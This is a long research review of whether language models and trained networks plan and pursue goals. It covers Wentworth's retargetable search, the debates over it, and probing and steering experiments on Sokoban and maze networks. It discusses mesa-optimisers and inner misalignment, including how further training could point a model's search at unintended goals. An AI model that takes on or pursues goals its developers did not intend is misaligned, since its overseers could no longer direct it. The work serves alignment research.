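The tests disagree partly because they differ on how long a goal must last. MacDermott and colleagues' formula can give a positive score for a single decision, whereas Dennett's test favours goals that support many predictions. The "rabbit" plan begins at the line break and is no longer needed once the line ends. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, raise a similar doubt about whole AI agents, since many start each session with no memory of the last.

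A goal may also fail to carry over from one context to another. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, because a small change in a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues' score describes behaviour only in the situations tested. They suggest that a true goal would still predict behaviour when the situation changes, while a spurious one would predict it only where it coincided with the true one. The plan for "rabbit" is tied to one poem, so if anything carries over between poems, it is the more general aim of completing a rhyme.

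Another test is to block the system's usual route and see whether it finds a new one. Dennett uses the thermostat to show why this matters. An ordinary thermostat could equally well control the water level in a tank if someone connected it to different equipment, so its states are hardly about heat. If it could also see people shivering, work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and buy fuel from the cheapest dealer, it would detect changes in its surroundings and adjust to them, and it could do few other jobs without a redesign.

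When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model could end the line with "habit" instead, which suggests that the rhyme was the goal and "rabbit" was a replaceable means to it. To test whether the model also pursues a particular word, one could leave the "rabbit" features alone and force an awkward phrase into the middle of the line. A model that steered back to "rabbit" would show more persistence than one that continued from the new phrase without returning to the word. Everitt and colleagues ran a similar test by making a block tower fall while models were building it. Except for the Gemini models, those that scored higher on the main tasks were also more likely to rebuild.

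### Whose goal is it?

Even if a goal is present, it could belong to any of three things:

- The network: the trained weights, which are the same whatever text the model is working on.
- A temporary subroutine: activity inside the network that pursues something for a short time, such as the features that lead to "rabbit".
- The simulated character: the author or speaker whose text the model is predicting.

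In the couplet, the simulated poet wants to write a good rhyme, and a subroutine leads the line to "rabbit". It doesn't follow that the network wants to rhyme or to reach "rabbit". The same weights will produce a tax form without any rhymes if that is the next request.

Goldstein and Levinstein discuss two ways to make sense of such changes. One is to treat each session as a separate agent, so a model playing chess with someone wants to win and has no interest in the poetry it wrote for someone else the day before. This places the goal in something close to a simulated character. The other is to look for a stable goal underlying all the sessions, such as pleasing the user, which would belong to the network. A base model has no user to please, so its stable goal is harder to identify, unless it is prediction itself.

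When a network predicts the moves in a chess game, a player's planning does not by itself count as planning by the network. White looks ahead to choose a winning move, while a network that works out the same line uses the result to estimate how likely White is to play that move. If White is a beginner, the network should expect blunders.

MacDermott and colleagues' formula can give the same network different scores for different goals. Suppose that every move in a chess game is a choice between helping White and helping Black, and that a network writing both players' moves helps the player to move 80% of the time. The network scores zero for the goal of victory for White, because its good moves for Black cancel out its good moves for White. It scores 0.19 per move if the goal is victory for whichever player is to move. The goals in the text therefore help predict the moves, but they change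 with the player.

One reply is that a sufficiently detailed model of a planner is itself planning. On this view, a network that predicts the fork by working out Black's reply and the capture that follows is planning, just as a program that simulates a calculator is adding. dxu makes a related point about AlphaZero, a game-playing system whose network learned to match the results of a search. In a single pass, the network gives probabilities only for the next move, but dxu expects its internal computation to include some looking ahead. habryka answers that the network may simulate the search or develop a heuristic model of it.

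I think the reply is right about the computation, but it doesn't settle whose goal it is. A detective can plan a burglar's route without wanting to steal anything. The comparison is limited, though, because the detective doesn't carry out the burglary, whereas a language model can carry out its character's plan if its text controls a computer or a bank account.

### The limits of behavioural tests

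Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that an observer often can't tell from behaviour what a system wants. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese or just relief from hunger. If there are two mice, one that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing, and to find out, an observer has to model what each mouse expects of the other. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. Dennett also allows for rival interpretations that fit about equally well, but he holds that how well each one predicts is an objective fact.

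Researchers can reduce some of this ambiguity by changing the circumstances. The switch from "rabbit" to "habit" is evidence that the model was planning for a particular sound more than a particular word. It is much harder to tell whether the sound was itself the goal or a means of writing a good poem.

Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a maze with no cheese, where a mouse looking for cheese and a mouse wandering about may behave identically. MacDermott and colleagues' formula scores both at zero, which is best read as a lack of evidence. A next-token predictor in training is in much the same position, since it can't influence the text.

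The choice of what to measure can also determine the result. MacDermott and colleagues warn that any system that always makes the same choice in the same situation gets the maximum score if the goal being tested is to make those choices. They say that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would therefore not be very insightful. A system may also score low because nobody measured the goal it was pursuing.

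It is especially hard to infer a language model's goals and beliefs from its behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can usually guess that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, and work out its beliefs from there. We often know neither the goals nor the beliefs of a language model, so many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. In a purely conversational setting, what a model does is also not clearly distinct from what it says, so we have no separate actions to check its words against.

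These problems are a reason to look inside the system, but Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this will work either. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They argue that different networks can pursue the same goal in different ways, so there may be no common sign of it. But raw weights are hard to interpret. The rhyme researchers instead studied one network's activity while it worked, and confirmed their findings by changing that activity.

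### A language model agent in a grid world

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined both approaches in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move one square at a time towards a goal square in grids from 7×7 to 15×15. The prompt showed the whole grid and specified the goal. GPT-OSS-20B had also had training beyond prediction, and it reasons in writing before it answers. The results therefore concern an agent whose goal came from the prompt, and they can't show that next-token training produces goals.

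The agent made more mistakes on grids that were larger or had more walls. But its performance did not change significantly when the researchers rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start and the goal. This supports the idea that it was responding to the task and not to familiar layouts.

Arghal and colleagues trained probes to decode a map of the agent's surroundings from its internal vectors. On 11×11 grids, a small neural network correctly identified a square's contents 76% of the time, compared with 39% for a linear probe. The decoded map was imprecise, but even on the largest grids, the decoded positions of the agent and the goal were off by less than two squares on average. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, an average of 58% would have been correct on the decoded map. A purely behavioural test would count these moves as evidence against goal-directedness, though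 the agent may have been heading for the goal using an inaccurate map. Some of these moves could have fitted the decoded map by chance, since two of the four directions are often equally good.

Another probe decoded the agent's next ten moves at once. Before the written reasoning began, it got the first move right 41.5% of the time and all of the first five right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get 25% and 0.1%, but those rates are easy to beat because a sensible route often repeats the same move. After the reasoning, the probe's accuracy rose to 66.5% for the first move but fell for sequences of five or more. The agent seems to have had a rough plan before it reasoned and then to have concentrated on the next step.

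However, the researchers could not show that the agent used the information the probes had found. They replaced its vectors with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The agent's moves did not change when they did this in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had worked. Its moves changed only when they replaced vectors in every layer at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or just before the answer. So the evidence that this agent has a plan is weaker than the evidence of planning in the rhyme example.

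Their experiments with keys tested whether the agent could tell a means from an end. In some grids the agent needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and in others the key was useless.

| Grid | Reached the goal | Moves that were optimal | Took the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key needed for a door | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Key present but no door | 98.9% | 97.2% | 17% |
| Two equally short routes, useless key on one | 71.4% | 76.0% | 67.3% |
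| Two equally short routes, no key | 75.5% | 74.3% | – |

The agent always took the key when it needed it and usually left it alone when it didn't, as one would expect if the key was an instrumental goal. But it took the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves in those grids were towards the key. Non-optimal moves were rare, though, and how surprising the 75% is depends on where the keys were, since a step away from the goal may happen to be towards a key. When two routes were equally short, the agent took the key in about two thirds of runs, compared with about half for an agent with no preference. It succeeded slightly less often with the key present, but with only about 100 pairs of runs, this could easily be chance.

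Arghal and colleagues suggest that the agent learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the goal in the prompt did not always override this association. If so, the attraction to keys could equally be a goal of the network or of the kind of game player whose behaviour the network had learned to predict.

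## The argument that search can be pointed at other objectives

A car's navigation system plans a route to whatever destination the driver enters, whether the driver is going to visit a patient or commit a robbery. Some researchers expect language models to develop planning machinery that can likewise be used for different goals. If they are right, it doesn't matter much that the machinery arose to predict text, because it could still serve other goals later.

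### A goal goes in and a plan comes out

John Wentworth's *What's General-Purpose Search?* (2022) starts from the range of things people can do. Over about two years, one acquaintance of Wentworth's had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, set moderation policies for a website and ship books abroad in time for Christmas. Many of these tasks came up only once, and the acquaintance still did a decent job.

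Wentworth calls retargetable search "general-purpose search." It takes a goal and returns a plan, but it doesn't have to solve every possible problem. The term covers only planning, so gathering information and carrying out the plan are separate abilities.

The definition doesn't specify how the process works inside. Search can rule out a huge number of plans at each step without examining any of them individually. For example, a busy person planning a trip to the grocery store first looks for a free hour, then picks whichever shop is nearby at that time. If they want frozen food, they choose an hour just before they go home. Many people picture search as generating complete plans and throwing out the bad ones, but that would take far too long for most real problems.

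A standard route-finding algorithm called A* ("A star") also avoids comparing complete routes. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, it finds routes to cities along the way and keeps extending the most promising one. For each city $n$ it computes

$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the length of the best route found so far from the start to $n$, and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the distance still to go, such as the straight-line distance. A* next extends the route with the lowest total. The table shows three cities it might have reached from Los Angeles, with approximate distances in miles.

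| City | Road so far | Straight line to Seattle | Total for Seattle | Straight line to Denver | Total for Denver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacramento | 390 | 620 | 1,010 | 890 | 1,280 |
| San Francisco | 380 | 680 | 1,060 | 950 | 1,330 |
| Las Vegas | 270 | 870 | 1,140 | 610 | 880 |

A* continues from Sacramento if the destination is Seattle and from Las Vegas if it is Denver. The search is retargetable in the sense that changing the destination used to compute $h$ redirects it without changing the program or the map.

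### Where the shortcuts come from

Efficient search needs heuristics, which are rules of thumb about where to look. Wentworth argues that a search can usually be given a new goal without starting almost from scratch, because there are general methods for producing heuristics and many heuristics suit a wide range of goals.

The best understood of these methods is problem relaxation. The planner ignores most of a problem's constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses the solution as a guide to the full one. The straight-line distance in A* comes from ignoring that cars have to stay on roads or, in a maze, from ignoring the walls. This distance can never be longer than the real route, so A* is certain to find the shortest route when it uses this estimate. The busy shopper also relaxes the problem by looking for a free hour before thinking about anything else.

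Looking at the calendar first would also help the same shopper plan a meeting or a holiday. It would help much less if the shopper had plenty of time but lived far from any shops. The heuristic's usefulness therefore depends more on the shopper's circumstances than on the goal. Wentworth's explanation is that an environment has stable constraints, such as limited time and money, and the same few tend to get in the way of many different goals. Stored solutions to common subproblems are reusable for the same reason. If this is right, much of what a planner learns while pursuing one goal will help it with others in the same environment.

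### Why training might produce a general search

Part of the case for expecting trained networks to search is Hubinger and colleagues' argument that training favours compact solutions. Search is compact because a network that can search doesn't need to store an answer for every situation. Wentworth adds that compact solutions are easier for training to find, because they leave more of the weights free to vary. If each weight could take ten values, a solution that requires particular values for five weights would occur in 100 times as many networks as one that requires particular values for seven.

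Search is also useful for solving parts of a larger problem. When planning a drive to Seattle, a retargetable planner can treat the first leg to Sacramento as a separate problem, but one that accepts only the final destination can't. Even a system with a single final goal could therefore benefit from a search that accepts other goals.

In a comment, Thane Ruthenis added that agents often face situations they have never met and so can't have memorised the right response. Wentworth agreed that this was an important omission.

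The variety of goals in text may be another reason for a network trained to predict it to develop retargetable search. The record of a chess game contains the moves of two players who want opposite results, and human writing contains the plans of people with many kinds of goals. A search that could only look for ways for White to win would be of limited use in predicting Black's moves, while one that took the player's aim as an input would help predict both players. So if next-token training favours search at all, it probably favours a kind that can switch goals. But a network could also predict many kinds of people by learning separate rules of thumb for each, without any general search.

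### Retargeting as a way to align AI

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth had already proposed using this property to make AI safer. The proposal, "Just Retarget the Search", assumes that a trained AI has a general-purpose search inside it and an internal concept of something people would want the AI to aim at, such as what the user intends. Researchers would find both and rewire the AI so that the concept became the goal of the search.

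In A*, retargeting the search would be like changing the destination from Seattle to Denver. If this worked in a trained AI, it would solve the inner alignment problem, which is that the system may end up with a different goal from the one its developers trained it for. The developers would still have to decide what the goal should be. Wentworth guesses that an AI would have a more usable concept of the user's intentions than of human values in general. Researchers might also have to keep retargeting the search during training, while it was only partly formed, to prevent a badly aimed AI from emerging first.

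Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. At the end of 2025, in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth still described retargeting the search as the last step of the plan for alignment, though the research was mainly about how minds form concepts. One commenter replied that concepts like love and humour may depend on how human minds work, so an AI might not form them naturally. The commenter also found it hard to imagine how anyone could point even a retargetable search at what people would value after long reflection.

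The proposal and the safety worry both depend on whether changing a small part of a network can give its search a new goal. If researchers can make such a change, further training might make it too, whether or not anyone intends it.

### Can anyone change the goal by itself?

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah doubted that the AI systems that matter will contain retargetable search. Shah considered the idea a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with fairly weak arguments behind it. Search also takes a lot of compute. A model that can perform $10^{15}$ operations can't consider $10^{100}$ plans. It might consider ten plans, or a million, but then most of the work is in generating those plans.

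*Searching for Search* (2022), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, suggests measuring optimisation in bits, where narrowing $2^N$ possibilities down to one counts as $N$ bits. Suppose a model's heuristics reduce about a billion possible plans, or $2^{30}$, to eight, or $2^3$, and the model then picks the one that best serves its goal. The heuristics account for 27 of the 30 bits of optimisation and the final choice for only three. If someone changes the goal used in the final choice, the model will pick the best plan by the new goal, but only from the eight that the heuristics selected for the old one.

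Wentworth replied that a search could use relaxation to generate new heuristics for the new goal, and all 30 bits of optimisation would then be directed at that goal. Shah was not convinced, since the heuristics used in A* are already very specific to their setting and goal, and a powerful AI would presumably need much more specialised ones.

Shah and Wentworth had been imagining different systems. Shah was thinking of an AI that consists of one large search with a permanent goal. Since it would never have to plan for anything else, training could build shortcuts for that goal into every part of it. Wentworth was thinking of an AI that uses search as a component for solving many different problems. Shah found it less clear what retargeting would mean there, because another part of the system decides what the search should work on. He asked why, if researchers could replace that part with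 a fixed goal without crippling the AI, training hadn't already done the same with reward as the goal.

Wentworth answered that researchers should change only the "outermost call". A search for a route to Seattle may call itself to find a route to Sacramento, and again to find a way out of Los Angeles. Retargeting would replace Seattle, and the search would still generate its own intermediate stops. Shah agreed that a trained network could plausibly have this structure and saw no strong reason for retargeting to fail if it did. But Shah expected real systems to rely mostly on what they had learned about particular domains, with search playing a more cursory role.

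The outermost call would be harder to identify in a base model. Prediction is the only task common to all its texts, and the network may not represent that task as a goal anywhere. If it searches for White's best move, the search is at most an inner call that helps with one prediction. To retarget such a network, researchers would have to find whatever determines when it plans and on whose behalf.

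Shah and Wentworth also disagreed about retargeting search in humans. Shah didn't think anyone could easily do this to an adult, even with the ability to read and edit the brain. Wentworth thought it would basically work, since people take on new tasks all the time, but that the result would be quite unlike a normal human. Wentworth also said that most people spend most of their time relying on stored habits.

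Another commenter objected that the best planners for a given amount of computation are too specialised to retarget. The chess engine Stockfish combines a search that could work for other goals with heuristics that are useful only for winning. The commenter imagined retargeting it to maximise the largest number of pawns it has at any point in a game. (That number is always eight, because each player starts with eight pawns and can't gain more, so a better example would be having as many as possible after 40 moves.) Stockfish could still search through sequences of moves, but its estimates of who is winning would no longer be a good guide to which ones to explore. Someone would also have to recompute its endgame tables, which store the results of positions with few pieces left.

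The commenter thought that an AI retargeted in this way would be hopelessly outclassed by AIs with heuristics built for their own goals. Another participant replied that an AI general enough to be a serious danger must have learned methods that work on many tasks, so it could pursue a new goal reasonably well, even if it was better at its old one. This participant also expected less competition between AIs, so being less efficient would matter less.

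Stockfish is an extreme case, because its developers have only ever wanted it to win. A network trained on text by people with many different goals is under less pressure to specialise in one. The objection is also more of a problem for Wentworth's proposal than for the worry about later training, because researchers who rewire a finished AI must rely on its existing heuristics, whereas further training can supply better ones along with the new goal.

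### Does gradient descent favour search?

Ivan Vendrov argues in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) that compactness is the wrong thing to look at. A short program can be extremely slow. For example, one of the shortest ways to sort a list is to shuffle it at random until it is in order. A list of ten different items has 3,628,800 possible orders, so this takes millions of shuffles on average. Human programmers like short programs because their own time is more valuable than the computer's.

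Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights, works under a different constraint. Vendrov describes a network that can take at most 50 steps in sequence, with 100 million multiplications and additions per step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Gradient descent looks for the weights that give the best answers within those limits. Every candidate plan the network evaluates uses computation that could have gone into a better direct answer. The trained network may therefore be a loose collection of heuristics, or something people have no good intuitions about.

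Wentworth and Vendrov also disagreed about whether training tends toward compact solutions. Vendrov thinks it tends toward small weights, which may not be the same thing. If training had given GPT-3 a very compact solution, it should be possible to shrink the model by a factor of 10 to 100, but Vendrov reported in 2022 that performance dropped dramatically beyond a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq replied that being able to remove half the weights would already be a large effect, and had preliminary mathematics suggesting that small weights and simplicity are closely related.

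However, Vendrov came to regard problem relaxation as a strong argument for expecting something like A* inside trained networks. Vendrov accepted the argument from subproblems only for recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every step. Each layer of a transformer has its own weights. *Searching for Search* explains that a transformer needing the same subroutine at three stages of a search would have to learn it three times, in different layers. That would make the search much less compact than the argument assumes.

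The limitation is weaker when a model writes out its reasoning, because each new token goes through the same weights. The model can write down a subproblem, solve it and return to the main problem. The argument from subproblems is therefore stronger for models trained to reason at length than for the computation behind a single prediction.

Vendrov defines search more narrowly than Wentworth, as evaluating a number of candidates before returning the best one. On this definition, human reasoning is not very search-like either, since people rarely compare more than a few dozen possibilities. Vendrov also accepts that training could produce goal-directed behaviour without search. A thermostat compares the current temperature with a target and acts on the difference, and a network could learn a far more sophisticated version of this. So if Vendrov is right, networks are less likely to contain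 a general planner, but they could still have goals.

### Solving each problem or learning the answers

A related distinction helps to show which systems would be easy to retarget. Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, contrasts a direct optimiser, which works out a solution to each problem as it arises, with an amortised optimiser, which has learned to go straight from problems to solutions. (To amortise a cost is to spread it out, and here the cost of training is spread over all the later uses.) Leaving out the statistical details, a direct optimiser in situation $s$ chooses

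$$a^*(s)=\arg\max_a U(s,a)$$

where $U$ scores each possible answer $a$. An amortised optimiser is a function $f_\phi$ whose weights $\phi$ come from earlier training on a dataset $D$ of situations and solutions:

$$\phi^*=\arg\min_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[L(a,f_\phi(s))\right]$$

Here $L$ is the penalty for a wrong answer. Replacing $U$ immediately changes what a direct optimiser does, but the trained function $f_{\phi^*}$ contains no $U$, so giving it a new goal would generally require new data and more training.

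Next-token training fits the amortised description, with the preceding text as $s$ and the next token as $a$. Millidge expects amortised systems to stay close to the behaviour in their data, while a direct optimiser with enough computation could do things unlike anything it had done before. Suppose someone asks a language model for a textbook from 2100 on how to align AI. The training data contain no such book, only attempts by present-day people to imagine one, so a better predictor would imitate their speculation more accurately.

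Many systems combine direct and amortised optimisation. The Go program AlphaGo uses a learned network to suggest promising moves and then searches among them. People act out of habit on familiar tasks and plan more carefully when a task is new or difficult. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a summary of Millidge's essay, therefore suggests treating the two approaches as ends of a spectrum.

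A network trained to imitate solutions might also contain a direct optimiser, if solving the problem was the best way to predict the solution. Millidge thinks such an optimiser would be hard to fit into one pass through a transformer, which has a fixed number of layers and can't easily explore branching possibilities. It would be easier over many passes, since a model can read back what it has written. Millidge considers written step-by-step reasoning a basic form of planning.

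Some commenters thought Millidge was too confident about single passes. They said that nobody knows exactly what a direct optimiser requires, and that a network which imitates skilled planners may be doing something close to search. Another commenter replied that enough training could teach the network to imitate planners through heuristics alone. Leela's chess network provides some support for the view that such networks do something close to search, though it learned from the results of searches and not from ordinary text.

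### What search might look like inside a language model

To retarget a search, researchers would first have to find its target. This is easy in A*, where the target is a point on the map. *Searching for Search* admits that nobody knows what form the target would take in a search that a network has learned, or how it would connect to the rest of the computation.

The search might not represent complete plans. A chess player can look for threats instead of moves, since any good plan has to deal with them. Researchers who looked inside a network for a list of candidate moves would miss this kind of search. The network might also use concepts that are hard for researchers to recognise. Strong chess players remember a familiar group of pieces as one unit, and they lose their advantage over beginners when the pieces are in random positions. If researchers fail to find search, that is therefore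 evidence mainly against the particular form of search they were looking for.

An apparent success can also be misleading, since a probe that seems to detect whether the king is safe may be detecting how many pieces are left on the board. Interventions don't fully solve this, because it is hard to change the network's estimate of the king's safety without changing many other things.

*Searching for Search* suggests that transformers may be suited to a style of search in which a network uses a rough answer to identify constraints, then uses those constraints to find a better answer. Transformers often seem to form a rough answer in their early layers and improve it in later ones. However, the essay also presents as a serious possibility that language models use only "a giant bag of heuristics".

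The plans researchers have found in language models so far look specialised. For example, the "accountant" features in Qwen-3 seldom produced the right article in unrelated stories. There is more evidence of general planning in networks trained to plan, such as those that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, but *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) distinguishes them from language models because of that training.

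### An ability to pursue a goal

Suppose that next-token training does produce a general-purpose search. The network could then plan for a goal very different from prediction if something supplied one. But it would not necessarily have such a goal already, just as a navigation system that can find a route to any city doesn't tend to select a particular one. In a base model, the goals come from the text and change with it.

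The ability to plan still matters because developers seldom stop at a base model. Learning to plan can be very difficult, as it was for the networks that had to find a path through a graph, but giving a new goal to a network that can already plan may be much easier. Suppose only 10% of players at White's level see the best move in a chess position. Two base models both give that move a probability of 10%, and their next-token loss on the position is identical. One finds the move by searching and predicts that most players will miss it. The other has learned how often people choose moves like that.

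Suppose developers use reinforcement learning to reward both models for winning. The model that searches has already found the best move and only has to start playing it, while the other model has to learn how to tell that the move is good. The searching model could therefore change its behaviour much more quickly, and it might also play well in positions that the new training didn't cover. Tests of only the base models' predictions would give little warning of this difference.

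Wentworth similarly expects that a system could become much more capable quite suddenly if it learned general-purpose search after it had already learned many useful heuristics. This prediction does not specify what the system would use its new capability for. Reinforcement learning on a narrow task might direct the search toward a goal that affects the model's behavior only within that task, or toward one that also affects its behavior elsewhere.

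Developers can also supply a goal without changing any weights. They can write a program that repeatedly gets possible next steps from a language model, has the model rate them and carries out the best one. A commenter on Millidge's essay gives AutoGPT, an early program for running language models as agents, as an example of a direct optimiser built on top of an amortised one. The goal in such a program is a line of text, so anyone who can edit that text can retarget the search.

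## Experiments that redirect learned planners

It is easy to change a goal that someone has typed into a prompt. It is harder to change one inside a trained network, and the experiments that have tried to redirect learned planners have changed different things. With a car's navigation system, for example, someone could make it:

- take another road to Seattle, which changes the content of one plan,
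- go to Denver, which changes the goal, or
- prefer cheap routes to fast ones, which changes the criterion for scoring plans.

An experiment shows directly that a planner can be retargeted only if it changes the planner's goal or criterion. If researchers edit the route in a system's plan and the car takes the new road to Seattle, this shows that the plan controls the car, but not that the system could plan a trip to anywhere else.

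The best evidence comes from networks that play games or solve mazes. These were trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for completing the task, rather than by text prediction. Experiments on them can show whether a learned planner can be redirected to a new goal at all, but not whether next-token training would produce such a planner.

### Changing the route in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays on an 8×8 grid with four boxes. The network has no built-in search, but it has a memory and runs its layers three times before each move.

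The researchers trained probes to predict, from the network's vector for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto that square and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Across the board, these predictions trace routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before its first move, the routes became more accurate, as one would expect if it was still searching.

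They then built 200 levels where the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 where one box had a short and a long route to its target. The network normally takes the short route. To make it take the long one, they added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and its vector for the correct direction at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, compared with edits that used random vectors of similar size.

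| Layer edited | Player's route | Random vectors | Box's route | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random vectors varied a lot, but the probes' vectors did better in every layer, so the network seems to follow these plans. However, the edits changed only the route, and the boxes still ended up on the targets. Similarly, steering a language model from "rabbit" to "habit" changes the word, but the model still completes the rhyme. The researchers also repeated the "never" edit at every step, so we can't tell whether the network would have kept to the long route by itself.

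### How the Sokoban planner chooses a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how a similar network makes its plans. They found that it stores plans in particular channels, each holding one number for every square. A high number in a "box right" channel means that the network plans to push a box right from that square. When they erased the values that 59 of these channels carried over from the previous step, the share of levels solved dropped by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%.

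The weights between the channels show how a plan forms. Some weights start short pieces of path at the boxes and targets, and others extend each piece a few squares at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. A wall adds negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it. If two paths would push the same box in different directions, each weakens the other until only the stronger is left. The network had trained only on 10×10 boards, but multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 let it solve a 40×40 level.

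The network doesn't appear to keep track of how long each path is, even though its training reward included a small penalty for every step. It generally takes the shorter path because that path connects a box to a target sooner and then suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network take the longer of two paths. Their intervention comes closer than Bush and colleagues' edits to changing the network's criterion for choosing between plans, since it exploits the way the network makes that choice. But the preference for short paths is a side effect of how paths grow, so there may be no single setting that would reverse it.

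Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser. It does build plans internally and choose between them, and its way of choosing differs from the training reward, though they describe the difference as benign. This doesn't settle whether its goal can be replaced. Moving a target on the board gives the network a new destination, but it still aims to get boxes onto targets, because that aim is built into the weights that start paths at targets. A good test would be to alter those weights so that paths start from the corners of the board instead. If the rest of the planner then pushed boxes into corners, the network would be retargetable in a much stronger sense.

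### Moving the destination in a maze

An earlier experiment came closer to changing a goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network with 3.5 million weights that takes an image of a maze as input and moves through the maze one step at a time. During training, the network was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the 5×5 area at the top right.

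When the cheese is somewhere else, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes towards the top right. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the two, it reached the cheese 71% of the time. Three measures of distance predicted its choice 82% of the time, so it seems to have two goals and to choose between them based partly on the layout of the maze.

Halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels had high values at the location of the cheese. The researchers replaced the values in these channels with those from another maze. This changed the network's preferred move at the point of choice in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

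They then set a single number in one channel to a high value at a square of their choice. In some mazes, the network ignored the real cheese and went to that square. To measure how reliable this was, they removed the cheese and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities $p_i$ that the network gave to the right move at each of the $n$ steps to the chosen square:

$$P=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

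Averaged over all the squares in 13×13 mazes, the per-step probability $P$ was 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. If every move on a ten-step route had a probability of 0.695, the network would follow it without a mistake less than 3% of the time, although it might still arrive after a detour. The edits worked best for squares near the path to the top right corner. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any of the edits, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in ways the researchers did not find.

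This is the clearest case so far of researchers giving a trained network a new destination. The network could use its maze-solving ability to reach places where it had never found cheese in training. But the edit may have changed the network's representation of the maze rather than its goal. If the network now represents cheese as being at the chosen square, it is still pursuing cheese, and the edit is like moving Seattle on a navigation system's map instead of entering a new destination. In another experiment that supports this reading, Mini and colleagues subtracted the difference that cheese makes to the network's internal activity, which often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Their experiments also don't show whether the network works out a route in advance or picks each step by simpler rules.

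### Does reinforcement learning reuse what the base model learned?

Researchers rarely edit the goals of language models by hand, but developers routinely train these models further, often by reinforcement learning, which can reward a choice for its consequences. If this training mainly reuses abilities the base model already has, planning that arose to predict text could soon serve a different objective.

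Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ per attempt,

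$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. It solves 2% of the problems on the first attempt and about 99% within 256 attempts. Now suppose reinforcement learning raises the chance to 90% on 60% of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. The model then solves 54% on the first attempt, but no more than 60% however often it tries.

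Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had many. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved at the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

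Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 very hard problems from a school mathematics test, and for 24 of them, the base model had produced at least one valid solution. It also gave high probability to the further-trained model's solutions, though the researchers checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions beat its base model even when both had many attempts. The researchers leave open whether much more reinforcement learning would change these results.

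A follow-up helps to explain the result. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point to a limitation of a common method in which the model makes several attempts at each problem. If $r_i$ is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the training signal for attempt $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon}$$

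where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. If every attempt fails, every $r_i$ equals the mean and the signal is zero. With eight attempts at a problem that the model solves once in a thousand tries, this happens more than 99% of the time. Training can therefore do little to strengthen a solution that the base model almost never produces.

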